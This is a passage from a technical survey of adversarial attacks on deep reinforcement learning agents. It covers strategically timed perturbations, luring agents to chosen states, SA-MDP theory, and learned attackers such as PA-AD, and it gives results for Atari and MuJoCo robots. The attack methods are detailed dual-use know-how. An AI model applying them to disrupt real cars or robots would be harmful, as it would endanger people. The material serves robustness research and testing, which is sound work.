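Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, independently studied the same kind of attack on a Pong agent trained with A3C. They first checked whether the attack needs the gradient or whether any disturbance of the screen would do. Random noise, drawn uniformly between 0 and β for each pixel, had little effect up to β = 0.02 but severely hurt performance from β = 0.05. FGSM succeeded at far lower levels, and their timing experiments used ε = 0.001. The agent therefore tolerates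 a fair amount of ordinary noise, and good performance on a noisy screen is weak evidence that it resists attack.

They then tried to attack less often, using three schedules:

- Perturb every tenth frame and leave the nine between untouched. This was not very effective.
- Compute a perturbation every tenth frame and add the same one to the next nine. This did as much damage as computing a new one for every frame.
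- Perturb a frame only when the agent's value function, computed on the original frame, exceeds 1.4. This was very effective.

The second schedule cuts the attacker's computation by a factor of ten without reducing the number of altered frames. It works because a perturbation stays harmful for a while as the scene changes, though Kos and Song did not look for one that would stay effective for a whole episode.

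Kos and Song reasoned that a high expected return means the agent is close to winning a point, so an attack at that moment should harm it most. The guided attack did much more damage than the first, blind schedule. The comparison is close to a controlled test because the guided attack altered about 120 frames per episode and the blind one about 125.

Kos and Song also continued training the agent while perturbing its input. Afterwards it resisted FGSM perturbations, including some much larger or smaller than those used in the extra training. They did not test it against stronger attacks and warned that these might still succeed. They also plotted the agent's most common action over a two-dimensional slice of possible inputs around one frame. The plots gave some reason for caution, because small movements within the slice changed the action, and the regions for each action seemed even more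 broken up after the extra training. The plots also showed that the game's six actions have only three different effects, so an untargeted attack can replace the preferred action with another that moves the paddle in the same way.

### A limited number of attacked steps

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, treated timing as a problem in its own right. Perturbing every frame, they argued, ignores the fact that successive observations are related, and it gives a defender more chances to notice. They wrote the attacker's task as an optimisation over an episode of L steps:

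minimise R₁(s̄₁, …, s̄_L), where s̄ₜ = sₜ + bₜδₜ, each bₜ is 0 or 1, and Σₜ bₜ ≤ Γ

Here R₁ is the agent's expected return from the first step, δₜ is the perturbation prepared for step t, and bₜ indicates whether the attacker uses it. The constant Γ, much smaller than L, caps the number of attacked steps.

Nobody can solve this exactly for a real game. Even a 100-step episode has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible schedules, and each strike changes what the agent observes afterwards, so the attacker cannot judge the steps one at a time. Lin and colleagues therefore split the problem in two and used a rule of thumb for each part.

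To decide when to attack, they measured the preference gap, the difference between the probabilities of the agent's most and least preferred actions:

c(s) = maxₐ π(a | s) − minₐ π(a | s)

For a DQN, they first converted the Q-values to probabilities with the softmax, again with T = 1. The attacker strikes whenever c(s) ≥ β, where β is a threshold. If a policy gives its three actions probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%, c(s) is 0.88, and if it gives each a third, c(s) is zero. When a game offers many actions, the least likely one usually has a probability near zero, so c(s) is close to the probability of the most likely action and roughly measures the agent's confidence.

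Lin and colleagues illustrate the idea with Pong. While the ball is far from the paddle, the gap is small and a perturbation does the agent no harm. When the ball is close and the agent strongly prefers to move up, a perturbation makes it move down and miss.

They targeted the policy's least preferred action. They used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which repeatedly optimises a small perturbation to produce a chosen output, and stopped once the largest change to any pixel was below 0.007, or just under two brightness levels. Targeting the least preferred action avoids one weakness of the earlier attacks, since FGSM may only switch a policy from its preferred action to a good second choice.

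The threshold β controls the number of strikes only indirectly. An attacker who may alter exactly twenty frames has to guess which β will trigger twenty strikes at the right moments, without knowing how the episode will unfold. The attacker must also read every observation and run the policy on it to compute the gap, so timing the strikes reduces the number of altered frames but not the access the attacker needs.

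Lin and colleagues tested the timed attack on agents trained with DQN and A3C in five games: Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Q*bert and Chopper Command. They varied β and recorded the lowest share of attacked steps that reduced the score as much as attacking every step. On average, this share was 25%.

That figure shows that three quarters of the strikes in a constant attack are unnecessary. It does not show how much of the reduction comes from using the preference gap to time strikes, because Lin and colleagues did not compare their schedule with attacking a random quarter of the steps. Kos and Song's test with matched numbers of frames is better evidence that timing matters, though it covers only one game and uses a different signal. Neither group built a detector, so the claim that fewer strikes are harder to notice remained untested.

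The DQN agents were again more vulnerable than the A3C agents, except in Pong, where Huang and colleagues had found DQN especially vulnerable. A3C usually plays Atari games better than DQN, so Lin and colleagues suggest that stronger agents may be more robust in general. A comparison of two algorithms is weak evidence for this, and the reversal in Pong suggests that which algorithm is more robust depends partly on the attack.

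### Luring an agent to a chosen state

The second attack in the same paper has a different aim. Instead of lowering the score, the attacker tries to bring the agent to a chosen state H steps later, for instance to steer a car into a particular obstacle. Lin and colleagues call this the enchanting attack. It needs a forecast of what the agent's actions will lead to, which they obtained from a video prediction model, a network trained on recordings of the game to draw a future screen from the current screen and a list of actions. The attack repeats the following steps:

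1. Sample 2,000 random sequences of H actions and predict the final screen for each.
2. Rank the sequences by the distance between the predicted screen and the target screen. Keep the best 400 and adjust the sampling probabilities towards them.
3. Sample again from the adjusted probabilities, for five rounds in all, and take the sequence that ends closest to the target as the plan.
4. Compute a perturbation that makes the agent take the first action of the plan.
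5. Let the game respond, then discard the rest of the plan and start again from the new state.

Replanning after each action keeps errors from accumulating. If a perturbation fails and the agent takes a different action, or an enemy moves unexpectedly, the next plan starts from the actual state of the game.

Lin and colleagues generated targets at random to avoid choosing convenient ones by hand. They saved the game at one of ten points in an episode, played H random actions (for values of H from 1 to 120), recorded the resulting screen as the target, and restored the saved game. They counted an attack as a success if the agent's final screen was within a fixed distance of the target.

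For horizons below 40 steps, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where several enemies move at random, which made the predicted screens less accurate. A longer horizon should also make the attack harder, because the model has to predict further ahead and the agent has more chances to leave the planned path.

A 70% success rate may not fully carry over to dangerous targets. The targets were screens that random play reached within a few steps, so they may have resembled the starting screen or one the agent would have reached anyway, and Lin and colleagues report no success rate without an attack for comparison. Distance between whole screens is also a coarse measure of success in games where the point depends on a ball only a few pixels in size. In addition, the targets were ordinary game states, whereas a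 well-trained agent has learned to avoid disastrous ones. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, considered the approach unreliable over long horizons because the attacker must both predict the future accurately and force the agent to follow the plan.

### Where the preference gap goes wrong

The timing rule uses the agent's confidence to estimate how much the choice of action matters, but confidence can be high even when the choice hardly matters. Training with A3C raises the probability of whichever action turns out better, even by a small margin, so a policy can end up giving nearly all the probability to an action that is only slightly better than the others. A3C adds a small reward for keeping the probabilities spread out, but this only partly offsets the effect.

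For a DQN, the difference in Q-values is more meaningful because Q is measured in reward, but the softmax distorts it. Three actions with Q-values of 5.0, 4.9 and 4.0 give a preference gap of 0.28. If the game awarded ten times as many points for everything, an agent could play identically with Q-values of 50, 49 and 40, and the gap would be 0.73. An attacker therefore has to tune β separately for each game. The softmax also hides differences between serious mistakes. With two actions, a mistake that loses 10 points and one that loses 100 both give a gap of almost exactly 1.

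Sun and colleagues tested the rule in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. They divided the steering into seven positions so that a policy trained with A3C would have a short list of actions to rank. In a sample run, the preference gap was large on a straight (steps 65 to 95), where a single steering error is easy to correct. They explain that the car earns more reward there, which makes the policy's preference strong. The dangerous stretch came later, near a corner (steps 105 to 135).

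Their own method, the critical point attack, uses a forecast instead of the agent's confidence to decide when to strike. For each possible wrong action, a learned model predicts where the car will be three steps later, and the attacker strikes if that position is far enough from the centre of the road. The table compares the number of attacked steps each method needed for a similar loss of reward.

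| Game | Preference gap | Forecast of damage |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 6 | 2 |
| Breakout | 5 | 2 |
| TORCS | about 80 | 1 |

The forecast does better in this comparison partly because the attacker knows more. Sun and colleagues trained their prediction models on about 20 million frames and defined danger by hand for each game, as the car's distance from the centre line or the paddle's distance from the ball. The preference gap can be computed from the policy's output alone. In Pong and Breakout, the two measures also rose and fell at similar times. The preference-gap rule seems to work when the agent has a strong preference at the moment that decides a point, and to fail when the agent is confident about routine actions.

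Another limitation is that c(s) requires a finite list of actions, so an attacker has no least preferred action to aim for when a policy outputs a continuous value such as a steering angle. *Tactics* left this case open. *Strategically-timed State-Observation Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* later proposed a timed attack for continuous control and criticized the existing rules for lacking a theoretical basis.

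### Comparing the signals at equal cost

*Minimalistic Attacks* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) used a different signal to choose which frames to attack: the entropy of the action probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread. In Breakout, attacking about 1% of the frames was enough to ruin a DQN agent's play. Like the preference gap, entropy depends only on the policy's output, so it also reflects the policy's confidence.

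A fair comparison of such signals has to fix the number of attacked steps and exclude the effect of perturbation quality. A suitable test comes from *EDGE* (2021), a paper on explaining agents' behaviour. Guo, Wu and colleagues looked for the steps that contribute most to the final result, then checked their choice by forcing the agent to act at random at those steps. Random actions at 30 steps lowered a Pong agent's win rate by about 65 percentage points. The test doesn't alter the agent's observations, so the result depends only on the choice of steps.

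In *StateMask*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) used the same test to compare several signals, attacking 10% of the steps each time. One signal was the value function, as in Kos and Song's attack. Another was the Q-value of the best action minus the average over all actions, which is similar to the preference gap without the softmax. Their own signal came from a second network, the mask, trained to replace as many of the agent's actions as possible with random ones while keeping its total reward the same, so the steps it leaves alone are the ones that matter. The table gives the change in the agent's win rate, in percentage points.

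| Game | Highest value | Largest Q-value gap | Learned mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −0.4 | −36.2 | −84.9 |
| You Shall Not Pass (a runner against a blocker) | −14.8 | −28.9 | −35.9 |
| Connect 4 | −26.3 | −22.6 | −35.4 |
| DouDizhu (a card game) | −18.6 | −25.2 | −29.9 |
| StarCraft II | −77.3 | −72.0 | −83.0 |

Attacks timed by the mask did the most damage in every game, so the agent's own estimates, the value function and the Q-value gap, both miss important steps. Attacks timed by the Q-value gap did more damage than those timed by the value function in three games and slightly less in two.

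In Pong, the value function was almost useless for timing attacks, which is hard to reconcile with Kos and Song's success in the same game. A high V(s) means that the agent is in a good position, but it does not directly measure whether the next action matters. Cheng and colleagues point out that a Pong agent can move at random for several steps after hitting the ball, while the ball travels towards the opponent. After a good shot, the value is probably high during those steps. Kos and Song's threshold of 1.4 may have selected frames before the decisive hit, and they also used gradient perturbations and a different agent. Neither paper establishes which of these differences explains the conflicting results. Kos and Song's result therefore does not show that the value function is a reliable guide to when to attack, even in Pong.

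### Recovery after a wrong action

After one forced mistake, an agent goes back to choosing good actions at the next clean observation. This explains why perturbing every tenth frame had so little effect in Kos and Song's experiment. The attack altered about 125 frames per episode, which would have been plenty if the errors had added up, but the agent had nine clean frames after each altered one to move the paddle back.

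Because an agent can recover from a single wrong move, any rule that scores each step separately can also miss attacks that need two strikes in a row. Suppose the paddle is in line with a ball that will arrive in two steps, and is wide enough to catch it from one move away. The paddle will still catch the ball after one wrong move, but not after two. At the first step, even a perfect Q function shows no difference between the actions, because it does not account for the second strike. An attacker who waits for a large difference would never make the first strike, even though the second can only win the point if the first has been made.

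Sun and colleagues found this pattern in practice. In both Pong and Breakout, they needed to attack at least two steps to keep the paddle from reaching the ball. Their attack considers pairs of wrong actions, so it can find a pair that does harm even when neither action would alone. The preference gap still rises in Pong as the ball approaches, because trained policies are confident then whether or not one mistake would lose the point. That probably explains why Lin and colleagues' rule works in Pong, though it wastes some strikes.

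In the driving game, one wrong turn of the wheel was enough, and it usually led to a collision or a loss of control. Because the car was moving fast, the error affected several later steps, and near a corner the agent had no room to correct it. The number of strikes an attack needs therefore depends on the environment as well as the policy. The attacker has to strike repeatedly within a short time if the agent can undo its mistakes, but can otherwise wait for a single critical moment.

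A false observation can remain in the internal state of an agent with a memory after the screen is clean again, which could slow its recovery. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents that learn a model of their environment and carry an estimate of its state from frame to frame. One of these agents, R2-Dreamer, scored 49% of the maximum on four simulated control tasks, averaged over budgets up to 0.12, when an attack on its action probabilities altered every frame. It scored 72% when the attack altered every second frame and 93% when it altered every fourth, close to the 95% it reached under random noise on the same schedule. A few clean frames between attacks were enough for it to correct most of the damage. Attacks on the first half of an episode generally did more harm than attacks on the second, because early errors had longer to affect what followed.

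An attacker who wants to use few strikes therefore has to predict how the agent will respond to each one. Sun and colleagues did this by searching a few steps ahead, and also trained a second agent to choose when to strike and which wrong actions to induce. Later researchers developed such learned attackers much further, and *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes each perturbation depend on the ones before it.

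## 2018 to 2022: finding the worst attack on a policy

An attacker who may alter every observation must still choose which wrong action to cause at each step. Huang and colleagues lowered the probability of the agent's preferred action, and Lin and colleagues aimed for the action that the policy rated lowest. Both attacks did a great deal of damage, but neither shows how much more a better attacker could do within the same budget. This matters for safety testing because the return measured under a weak attack can greatly overstate the policy's robustness. These methods judge each step on its own, as does the preference gap, which timed strikes by the policy's confidence. By 2021, researchers had attackers that learned from whole episodes and would accept a small loss now for a larger gain later.

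### Using the victim's own critic

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues, 2017) defined the worst action in a state as the one with the lowest Q-value. Many agents contain a critic, a network that estimates Q-values, so an attacker with full access can use it to score each perturbation before applying it.

Their simplest attack uses no gradients. The attacker draws random perturbations within the budget, checks which action the victim would take after each, looks up that action's Q-value in the true state, and keeps the perturbation with the lowest Q-value. A stronger version follows the gradient that makes the worst action more likely, tries several step lengths, and chooses among the results in the same way. FGSM does not check its result this way, so it may produce a perturbation that leaves the action unchanged.

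For a DQN, the worst action by this definition is the same one that Lin and colleagues targeted, because the softmax preserves the order of the Q-values. The critic is more useful when actions are continuous, because the attacker cannot pick the lowest-valued action from a list. Pattanaik and colleagues attacked agents trained with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), in which one network outputs an action, such as a set of joint torques, and a critic scores it. The attacker backpropagates the gradient of the critic's score through the action to the observation.

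They compared the attacks on two small control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, and driving an underpowered car out of a valley. The gradient attack with the critic's check reduced the reward most, and random search came second. Both reduced it more than the attack of Huang and colleagues. Random search probably did well because an observation has only four numbers in the first task and two in the second, so a modest sample covers most of the possible perturbations. On a game screen with 28,224 values, it would almost never find an effective perturbation.

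### Attacks that do not need the training critic

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, found a mistake in the gradient for continuous actions. The corrected attack starts at the true state s⁰ and repeats the step

sᵏ⁺¹ = sᵏ − η · proj[∇Q(s⁰, π(sᵏ))]

where η is the step size, proj keeps the result within the budget, and the gradient is with respect to sᵏ. The original attack had sᵏ in both places, so it scored the action as if the agent were really in the false state. Suppose a car is beside a wall and the attacker considers reporting a position in the middle of the road. Turning towards the wall may be harmless from the middle of the road, but the car will make the turn from where it actually is. Pattanaik and colleagues did use the true state in their final check, so the mistake affected only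 the direction of their search.

Even the corrected attack depends on how good the critic is, and some agents have no suitable critic. PPO, for example, learns V but not Q. An attacker can instead look for the false observation with the lowest V, but this finds an observation of a bad situation, and a good policy's response to that situation may happen to suit the true state too.

Zhang and colleagues proposed two attacks that avoid the training critic. The maximal action difference attack looks for the false observation ŝ that changes the victim's behaviour most:

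maximise D_KL(π(·|s) ‖ π(·|ŝ)) over all ŝ within the budget

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. For a policy that outputs an average action with a fixed random spread, maximizing the divergence means moving the average as far as possible relative to the spread. The gradient is zero at the starting point, where the two distributions are identical, so the attacker adds random noise to the gradient steps to move away from that point. Zhang and colleagues proved that a policy whose action probabilities change little under attack can lose only a limited amount of return. The converse does not hold, because the largest change in action is not always the most harmful, as when an attack makes a car swerve sharply away from a wall.

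The other attack, robust Sarsa, trains a new critic by running the victim and recording what happens. Sarsa is a standard algorithm that estimates Q for a fixed policy from sequences of state, action, reward, next state and next action. Zhang and colleagues added a second term to its loss:

L = Σ [r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]² + λ Σ max [Q(s, â) − Q(s, a)]²

The first sum makes the Q-values consistent with the recorded rewards. The second, weighted by λ, takes the largest change in Q over actions â close to a, which penalises a critic whose scores change sharply with small changes in the action. Without this term, the critic can be fragile, as image classifiers are, and an attacker following its gradient would then find actions that the critic wrongly scores as bad.

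The table gives average returns over 50 episodes for PPO agents that control robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d has two, and Humanoid has a full body.

| | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3,168 | 4,620 | 5,271 |
| Random noise | 2,915 | 4,480 | 5,648 |
| Observation with the lowest V | 1,799 | 4,589 | 5,495 |
| Maximal action difference | 1,505 | 4,469 | 1,140 |
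| Robust Sarsa | 779 | 914 | 1,036 |

On Walker2d, the attack that minimises V did less damage than random noise, and a tester who relied on it would have judged the agent almost immune. Maximal action difference was hardly better there, although it ruined Humanoid. Only robust Sarsa worked on all three robots. (Humanoid's return without an attack varied widely between episodes, which probably explains why it was higher with random noise.)

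### The attacker's own decision problem

All of these attacks choose a perturbation for its effect at the current step. To ask what the worst possible attacker would do over a whole episode, Zhang and colleagues defined the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). It adds one element to an ordinary MDP: for each state s, a set B(s) of the observations that the attacker may substitute for it. Each step of an episode then goes as follows:

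1. The environment is in the true state s.
2. The attacker picks a false observation ŝ from B(s).
3. The victim sees only ŝ and draws an action a from π(·|ŝ).
4. The environment pays a reward and moves to a new state s′, both of which depend on s and a. The false observation has no direct effect on either.

The paper gives the example of a car with a GPS error. The car plans a sensible route from the reported position, but hits a wall because its actual position is different.

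Suppose now that the victim has finished training and its policy no longer changes. To the attacker, the victim is then just another part of the environment, which responds to each false observation with fixed probabilities. Zhang and colleagues proved that the attacker faces an ordinary MDP:

| Element of an MDP | In the attacker's MDP |
|---|---|
| State | The true state s |
| Action | A false observation ŝ from B(s) |
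| Probability of moving to s′ | Σₐ π(a\|ŝ) p(s′\|s, a) |
| Reward | The victim's expected reward, negated |

In the third row, p(s′|s, a) is the probability that the environment moves from s to s′ after action a. The formula averages it over the actions the victim might take on seeing ŝ. The proof keeps the attacker within the budget by penalizing every observation outside B(s) heavily enough that the best attacker never chooses one.

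Everything already known about MDPs therefore applies to the attacker. A best attacker exists, and the same one is best from every starting state. It needs neither randomness nor memory, so it can always give the same false observation for the same true state. The victim's value under this attacker, Ṽ, satisfies

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′)]

where R is the victim's reward. The ordinary recursion for V has the same form without the minimum and with the true observation in place of ŝ. The right-hand side contains Ṽ and not V, which means that the attacker counts on attacking again at every later step. In a small problem, one can start with Ṽ = 0 everywhere and apply the formula repeatedly. Each round shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ, so with γ = 0.99 the error halves in at most 69 rounds.

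This result holds only while the victim's policy stays fixed. Finding the best policy against an attacker who responds to it is much harder. Zhang and colleagues showed that in some SA-MDPs no memoryless policy is best in every state.

### Two steps, three attackers

A small example shows what the step-by-step attacks miss. In it, an episode starts in state A and lasts two steps. Rewards are undiscounted, and the attacker can make the victim take any action.

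| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 1 | A |
| A | wait | 0 | A |
| A | forward | 0.8 | B |
| B | safe action | 0.5 | – |
| B | wrong action | −10 | – |

Without an attack, a well-trained victim stays twice and earns a return of 2. A myopic attacker, which seeks the lowest immediate reward, makes the victim wait twice and reduces the return to 0.

A critic-guided attacker looks up Q instead. At the first step, staying is worth 1 now and 1 later, waiting is worth 0 now and 1 later, and going forward is worth 0.8 now and 0.5 later. Waiting has the lowest total, so this attacker also picks it, then picks it again at the second step and ends with 0.

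A planner works backwards from the end. With one step left, an attacked victim gets 0 in state A and −10 in state B. The planner uses these figures to value the first step:

| First action | Immediate reward | Value according to the critic | Value if the attack continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| wait | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| forward | 0.8 | 1.3 | −9.2 |

At the first step, the planner makes the victim go forward, which earns almost the full reward. It then makes the victim take the wrong action, for a return of 0.8 − 10 = −9.2.

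The attacker chooses wrongly because the critic's values assume no later attack, when in fact the attacker will also choose the victim's action in state B. A more accurate critic would not help. Robust Sarsa estimates the same quantity more accurately, so an attacker using it would also choose "wait".

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021, a different group from the designers of the critical point attack) showed that this problem affects four kinds of step-by-step attack: making the best action less likely, making the worst action more likely, minimising Q, and maximising the change in the policy. For each kind, the paper constructs a decision problem in which the attack can miss the worst perturbations. In one of them, the best attacker makes the victim more likely to take its preferred first action, because that action leads to the state where the next perturbation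 reduces the victim's reward most. The proofs show that such cases exist, but not how often they arise in real tasks.

### Training an attacker by trial and error

The recursion for Ṽ requires a list of all the states and the probabilities of moving between them. A simulated robot has infinitely many states, and the attacker may not know the physics. But the attacker's problem is an MDP of the kind that reinforcement learning is designed to solve. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) therefore trains a second neural network as the attacker. At each step, this network receives the true state and outputs a change to it. The attacker clips the change to the budget, passes the changed state to the victim, and records the victim's reward with its sign reversed. PPO then adjusts the attacking network to increase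 the total of these reversed rewards.

This attacker doesn't need the victim's weights or gradients, because it treats the victim as part of the environment. But it must run the victim for a very large number of steps while observing the true states and rewards.

Zhang and colleagues tested the learned attack on PPO agents controlling four MuJoCo robots. The budgets are ℓ∞ limits on changes to the normalised sensor readings, and the returns are averages over 50 episodes.

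| Robot (budget) | No attack | Random noise | Maximal action difference | Robust Sarsa | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (0.075) | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d (0.05) | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| HalfCheetah (0.15) | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |
| Ant (0.15) | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |

Random noise of the same strength as the attacks reduced the return of Ant, a four-legged robot, by only 7%. Robust Sarsa largely stopped it from moving. The learned attack made both Ant and HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, move backwards, away from their goal. Moving backwards takes a long series of coordinated wrong actions, which an attacker that looks only one step ahead has no reason to set up.

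The advantage over robust Sarsa was much smaller on Hopper and Walker2d. In those tasks the episode ends when the robot falls, which limits how low the return can go.

Chance explains little of the difference. Ant's return under the learned attack had a standard deviation of 436, so the average over 50 episodes has a standard error of only about 60 points. However, Zhang and colleagues tried many training settings for robust Sarsa and the learned attack, and reported the lowest return they found for each. This is a reasonable way to look for the worst case, but an attack from a single training run might lower the return far less.

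### Fragile networks and fragile policies

An attack on a policy can succeed because the neural network processes its input incorrectly. For example, a change too faint to see can make a Pong agent miss the ball. A better network would avoid this error, but Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed that a policy can also fail under attack when it doesn't use a neural network.

The example is a gridworld, a board on which an agent moves one square at a time. Reaching the target gives a reward of 1 and ends the game, and stepping on a trap gives a reward of −1. The agent's policy is a table with the best action for every square, computed exactly. The attacker may report any of the four neighbouring squares to the agent in place of the true one.

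Without an attack, the agent walks to the target and earns 1. Zhang and colleagues solved the attacker's MDP for this board and obtained an attacker that repeatedly drives the agent into a trap, so the agent's undiscounted return falls without limit. The agent takes the right action for every square it sees, but it fails because the right action on one square can be disastrous on an adjacent one, and the table doesn't account for errors in the reported position.

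A three-state example from the group's 2020 paper separates the two weaknesses even more clearly. One action earns a reward of 1 in the first state, and the other earns 1 in the remaining two. With γ = 0.99, an agent that always picks the rewarded action has a discounted return of 100. If the attacker can report any state as any other, it can make this agent choose wrongly every time and reduce the return to 0. An agent that ignores its observations and picks each action with equal probability gets 50 with or without the attack. The best policy without an attack is therefore the worse of the two under attack, and better perception would not change this.

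In the gridworld, an agent with memory did much better against the same attacker, earning close to the full reward. Zhang and colleagues computed its policy, which uses a controller with eight internal states to base actions on past observations as well as the current one. The history presumably helps because the agent can use its past moves to narrow down where it could be. But this attacker was fixed, and a new one trained against the controller might be more effective.

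Which weakness matters more depends on the task and the perturbation budget. A change of a twentieth of a brightness level does not move the ball in Pong, so any failure it causes must come from the network. Zhang and colleagues also think the network is probably the main source of weakness in Atari games. An error of 0.15 in each of a robot's normalised sensor readings, however, could hide the difference between a stable posture and the start of a fall, so that even a perfect network could not tell them apart from a single observation.

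### A director and an actor

The learned attack worked on robots with at most 111 sensor readings. When Sun and colleagues tried it on Atari agents, it had almost no effect. A DQN agent that normally wins at Pong by 21 points still won by 20. The attacking network had to choose a value for every pixel by trial and error, with only the game score as feedback.

Sun and colleagues noticed that most of this search is unnecessary. A false observation affects the game only by changing the victim's action probabilities. An Atari screen has tens of thousands of values, while the games have at most 18 actions. Their attack, PA-AD (Policy Adversarial Actor Director), therefore learns which way to push the action probabilities and leaves the pixels to an ordinary gradient attack. It has two parts, and its "actor" is unrelated to the actor in A3C:

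1. The director, which learns by reinforcement learning, looks at the true state and picks a direction d. This is a list with one number per action that says whether its probability should rise or fall, and by how much relative to the others. The numbers add up to zero.
2. The actor, which does not learn, uses the victim's gradients to find a perturbation within the budget that pushes the probabilities as far as possible in that direction.
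3. The victim acts on the altered observation, and the director receives the victim's reward with its sign reversed.

In practice, the actor takes one FGSM step to increase

‖π(·|ŝ) − π(·|s)‖ + λ · cos(π(·|ŝ) − π(·|s), d)

The first term measures how far the probabilities have moved, and the cosine measures how well the movement lines up with d. Sun and colleagues set the weight λ to 1 and found that varying it from 0.2 to 5 made little difference. For a victim such as a DQN, which always takes its top-rated action, the task is simpler. The director picks an action, and the actor tries to make the victim rate it highest. In Pong, the director chooses among six actions at each step.

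Sun and colleagues proved that at least one of the worst attacks pushes to the limit of the budget in every state, so the director only has to search over directions. If the attacker gradually shifts the victim's probabilities in one state from their normal values towards some other set, and leaves all other states alone, the return either never rises or never falls along the way. So if a small push does harm, a larger one in the same direction does at least as much.

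The table shows average scores over 1,000 episodes for DQN agents. Sun and colleagues gave the learned attack and PA-AD the same number of training steps.

| Game (budget, pixels from 0 to 1) | No attack | Best action less likely | Lowest Q | Largest change in policy | Learned attack | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing (0.001) | 96 | 53 | 88 | 95 | 94 | 19 |
| Pong (0.0002) | 21 | −10 | 14 | 15 | 20 | −21 |
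| RoadRunner (0.0005) | 46,278 | 17,012 | 5,765 | 36,074 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Freeway (0.0003) | 34 | 12 | 15 | 22 | 34 | 9 |
| Seaquest (0.0005) | 10,650 | 3,820 | 6,468 | 5,718 | 8,152 | 2,304 |

PA-AD made the agent lose every point in Pong by changing each pixel by at most a twentieth of one brightness level. Saving the image in 8-bit form would erase a change this small, as it would the smallest perturbations of Huang and colleagues.

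The ranking of the step-by-step attacks changes from game to game. Minimising Q was the strongest of the three in RoadRunner and one of the weakest in Boxing, so a tester cannot know in advance which will be strongest. PA-AD's lead is sometimes small. In Seaquest, a momentum variant of the attack by Huang and colleagues reached a score of 2,337, practically the same as PA-AD's.

On the MuJoCo robots, Sun and colleagues attacked the same PPO agents as Zhang and colleagues, with the same budgets. PA-AD lowered Ant's return to −2,580, compared with −872 for Zhang and colleagues' learned attack. It also lowered returns further on Hopper (160, compared with 636) and Walker2d (804, compared with 1,086), but the learned attack was stronger on HalfCheetah (−660, compared with −356 for PA-AD). Both methods would find the worst attack if training solved their MDPs perfectly, so PA-AD fell at least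 304 points short of the worst case on HalfCheetah, and the learned attack fell at least 1,708 points short on Ant. PA-AD also did serious damage to agents trained with SA-PPO and alternating training, two defences that came out of the SA-MDP work.

How much damage an attacker of this kind does depends heavily on its training settings. Sun and colleagues tried 216 combinations of settings on Walker2d, whose normal return is 4,472. With the learned attack, most combinations left the return between 4,000 and 4,500, and only one brought it below 2,000. With PA-AD, about a fifth brought it below 2,000. A tester who trains a single attacker and sees little damage has therefore learned almost nothing about how robust the policy is. PA-AD is more reliable but needs white-box access, which the learned attack does not.

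### Attackers without a simulator

A planned attack requires the attacker to train a second agent while the victim runs in its environment. In *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Wang (2022) objected that this takes a long time and that attackers usually have no access to the training environment. Wang returned to choosing each perturbation separately, to study how much an attacker can do with access only to the policy.

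The natural step-by-step goal is to minimise the expected Q-value of the victim's next action, Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Q(s, a), but this attacker does not have Q. Wang showed that the policy can take its place if the probabilities follow the softmax relation

π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)/μ)

where μ is a positive number that may differ between states. Taking logarithms shows that log π(a|s) equals Q(s, a)/μ plus a constant, so it ranks the actions exactly as Q does. The attacker can then maximise −Σₐ π(a|ŝ) log π(a|s), which moves probability towards the actions that the victim would normally rate lowest.

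Wang's measure differs from maximal action difference in how much higher it scores attacks that push the victim towards its least likely actions. Suppose a victim normally gives its three actions probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%, and the attacker can raise either the second or the third to 98%, leaving 1% for each of the others. Maximal action difference scores the two options almost equally, at 3.9 and 4.1, while Wang's measure scores the third action clearly higher, at 3.9 against 2.5 for the second.

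The softmax relation is the weak point because Wang assumes an optimal policy. A trained policy only approximates an optimal one, so its probabilities may be a poor guide to which mistake would do the most harm. The preference gap has the same weakness.

Wang tested the attack on PPO agents in three Atari games, using seven steps of PGD and a budget of four brightness levels, and compared it with two others. One lowers the probability of the best action, and the other raises the probability of the worst. All three attacks almost completely disabled agents with ordinary training. They differed mainly against agents that had trained under attack. Wang's attack reduced those agents' returns significantly more than the others did in Space Invaders, but the gap was small in Boxing.

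The budget explains much of this. A budget of four brightness levels is nearly 80 times what PA-AD used in Pong, and large enough for even a crude attack to ruin an unprotected policy. An attacker who only wants such a policy to fail has little need to plan. Planning matters more when the budget is small, when the policy has some resistance, or when developers want to know the worst case before they release an agent. Developers also have the simulator that Wang's attacker lacks.

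## 2018 to 2025: attackers who cannot read the model or edit its input

An attacker who runs PGD needs the victim's weights and a way to change the image between the camera and the network. Developers testing their own models have both, but someone trying to disrupt another company's robot or car usually has neither, and may have only a few milliseconds to react to each frame. Researchers have since dropped these assumptions one at a time, starting with access to the weights.

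### Eavesdropping on a policy

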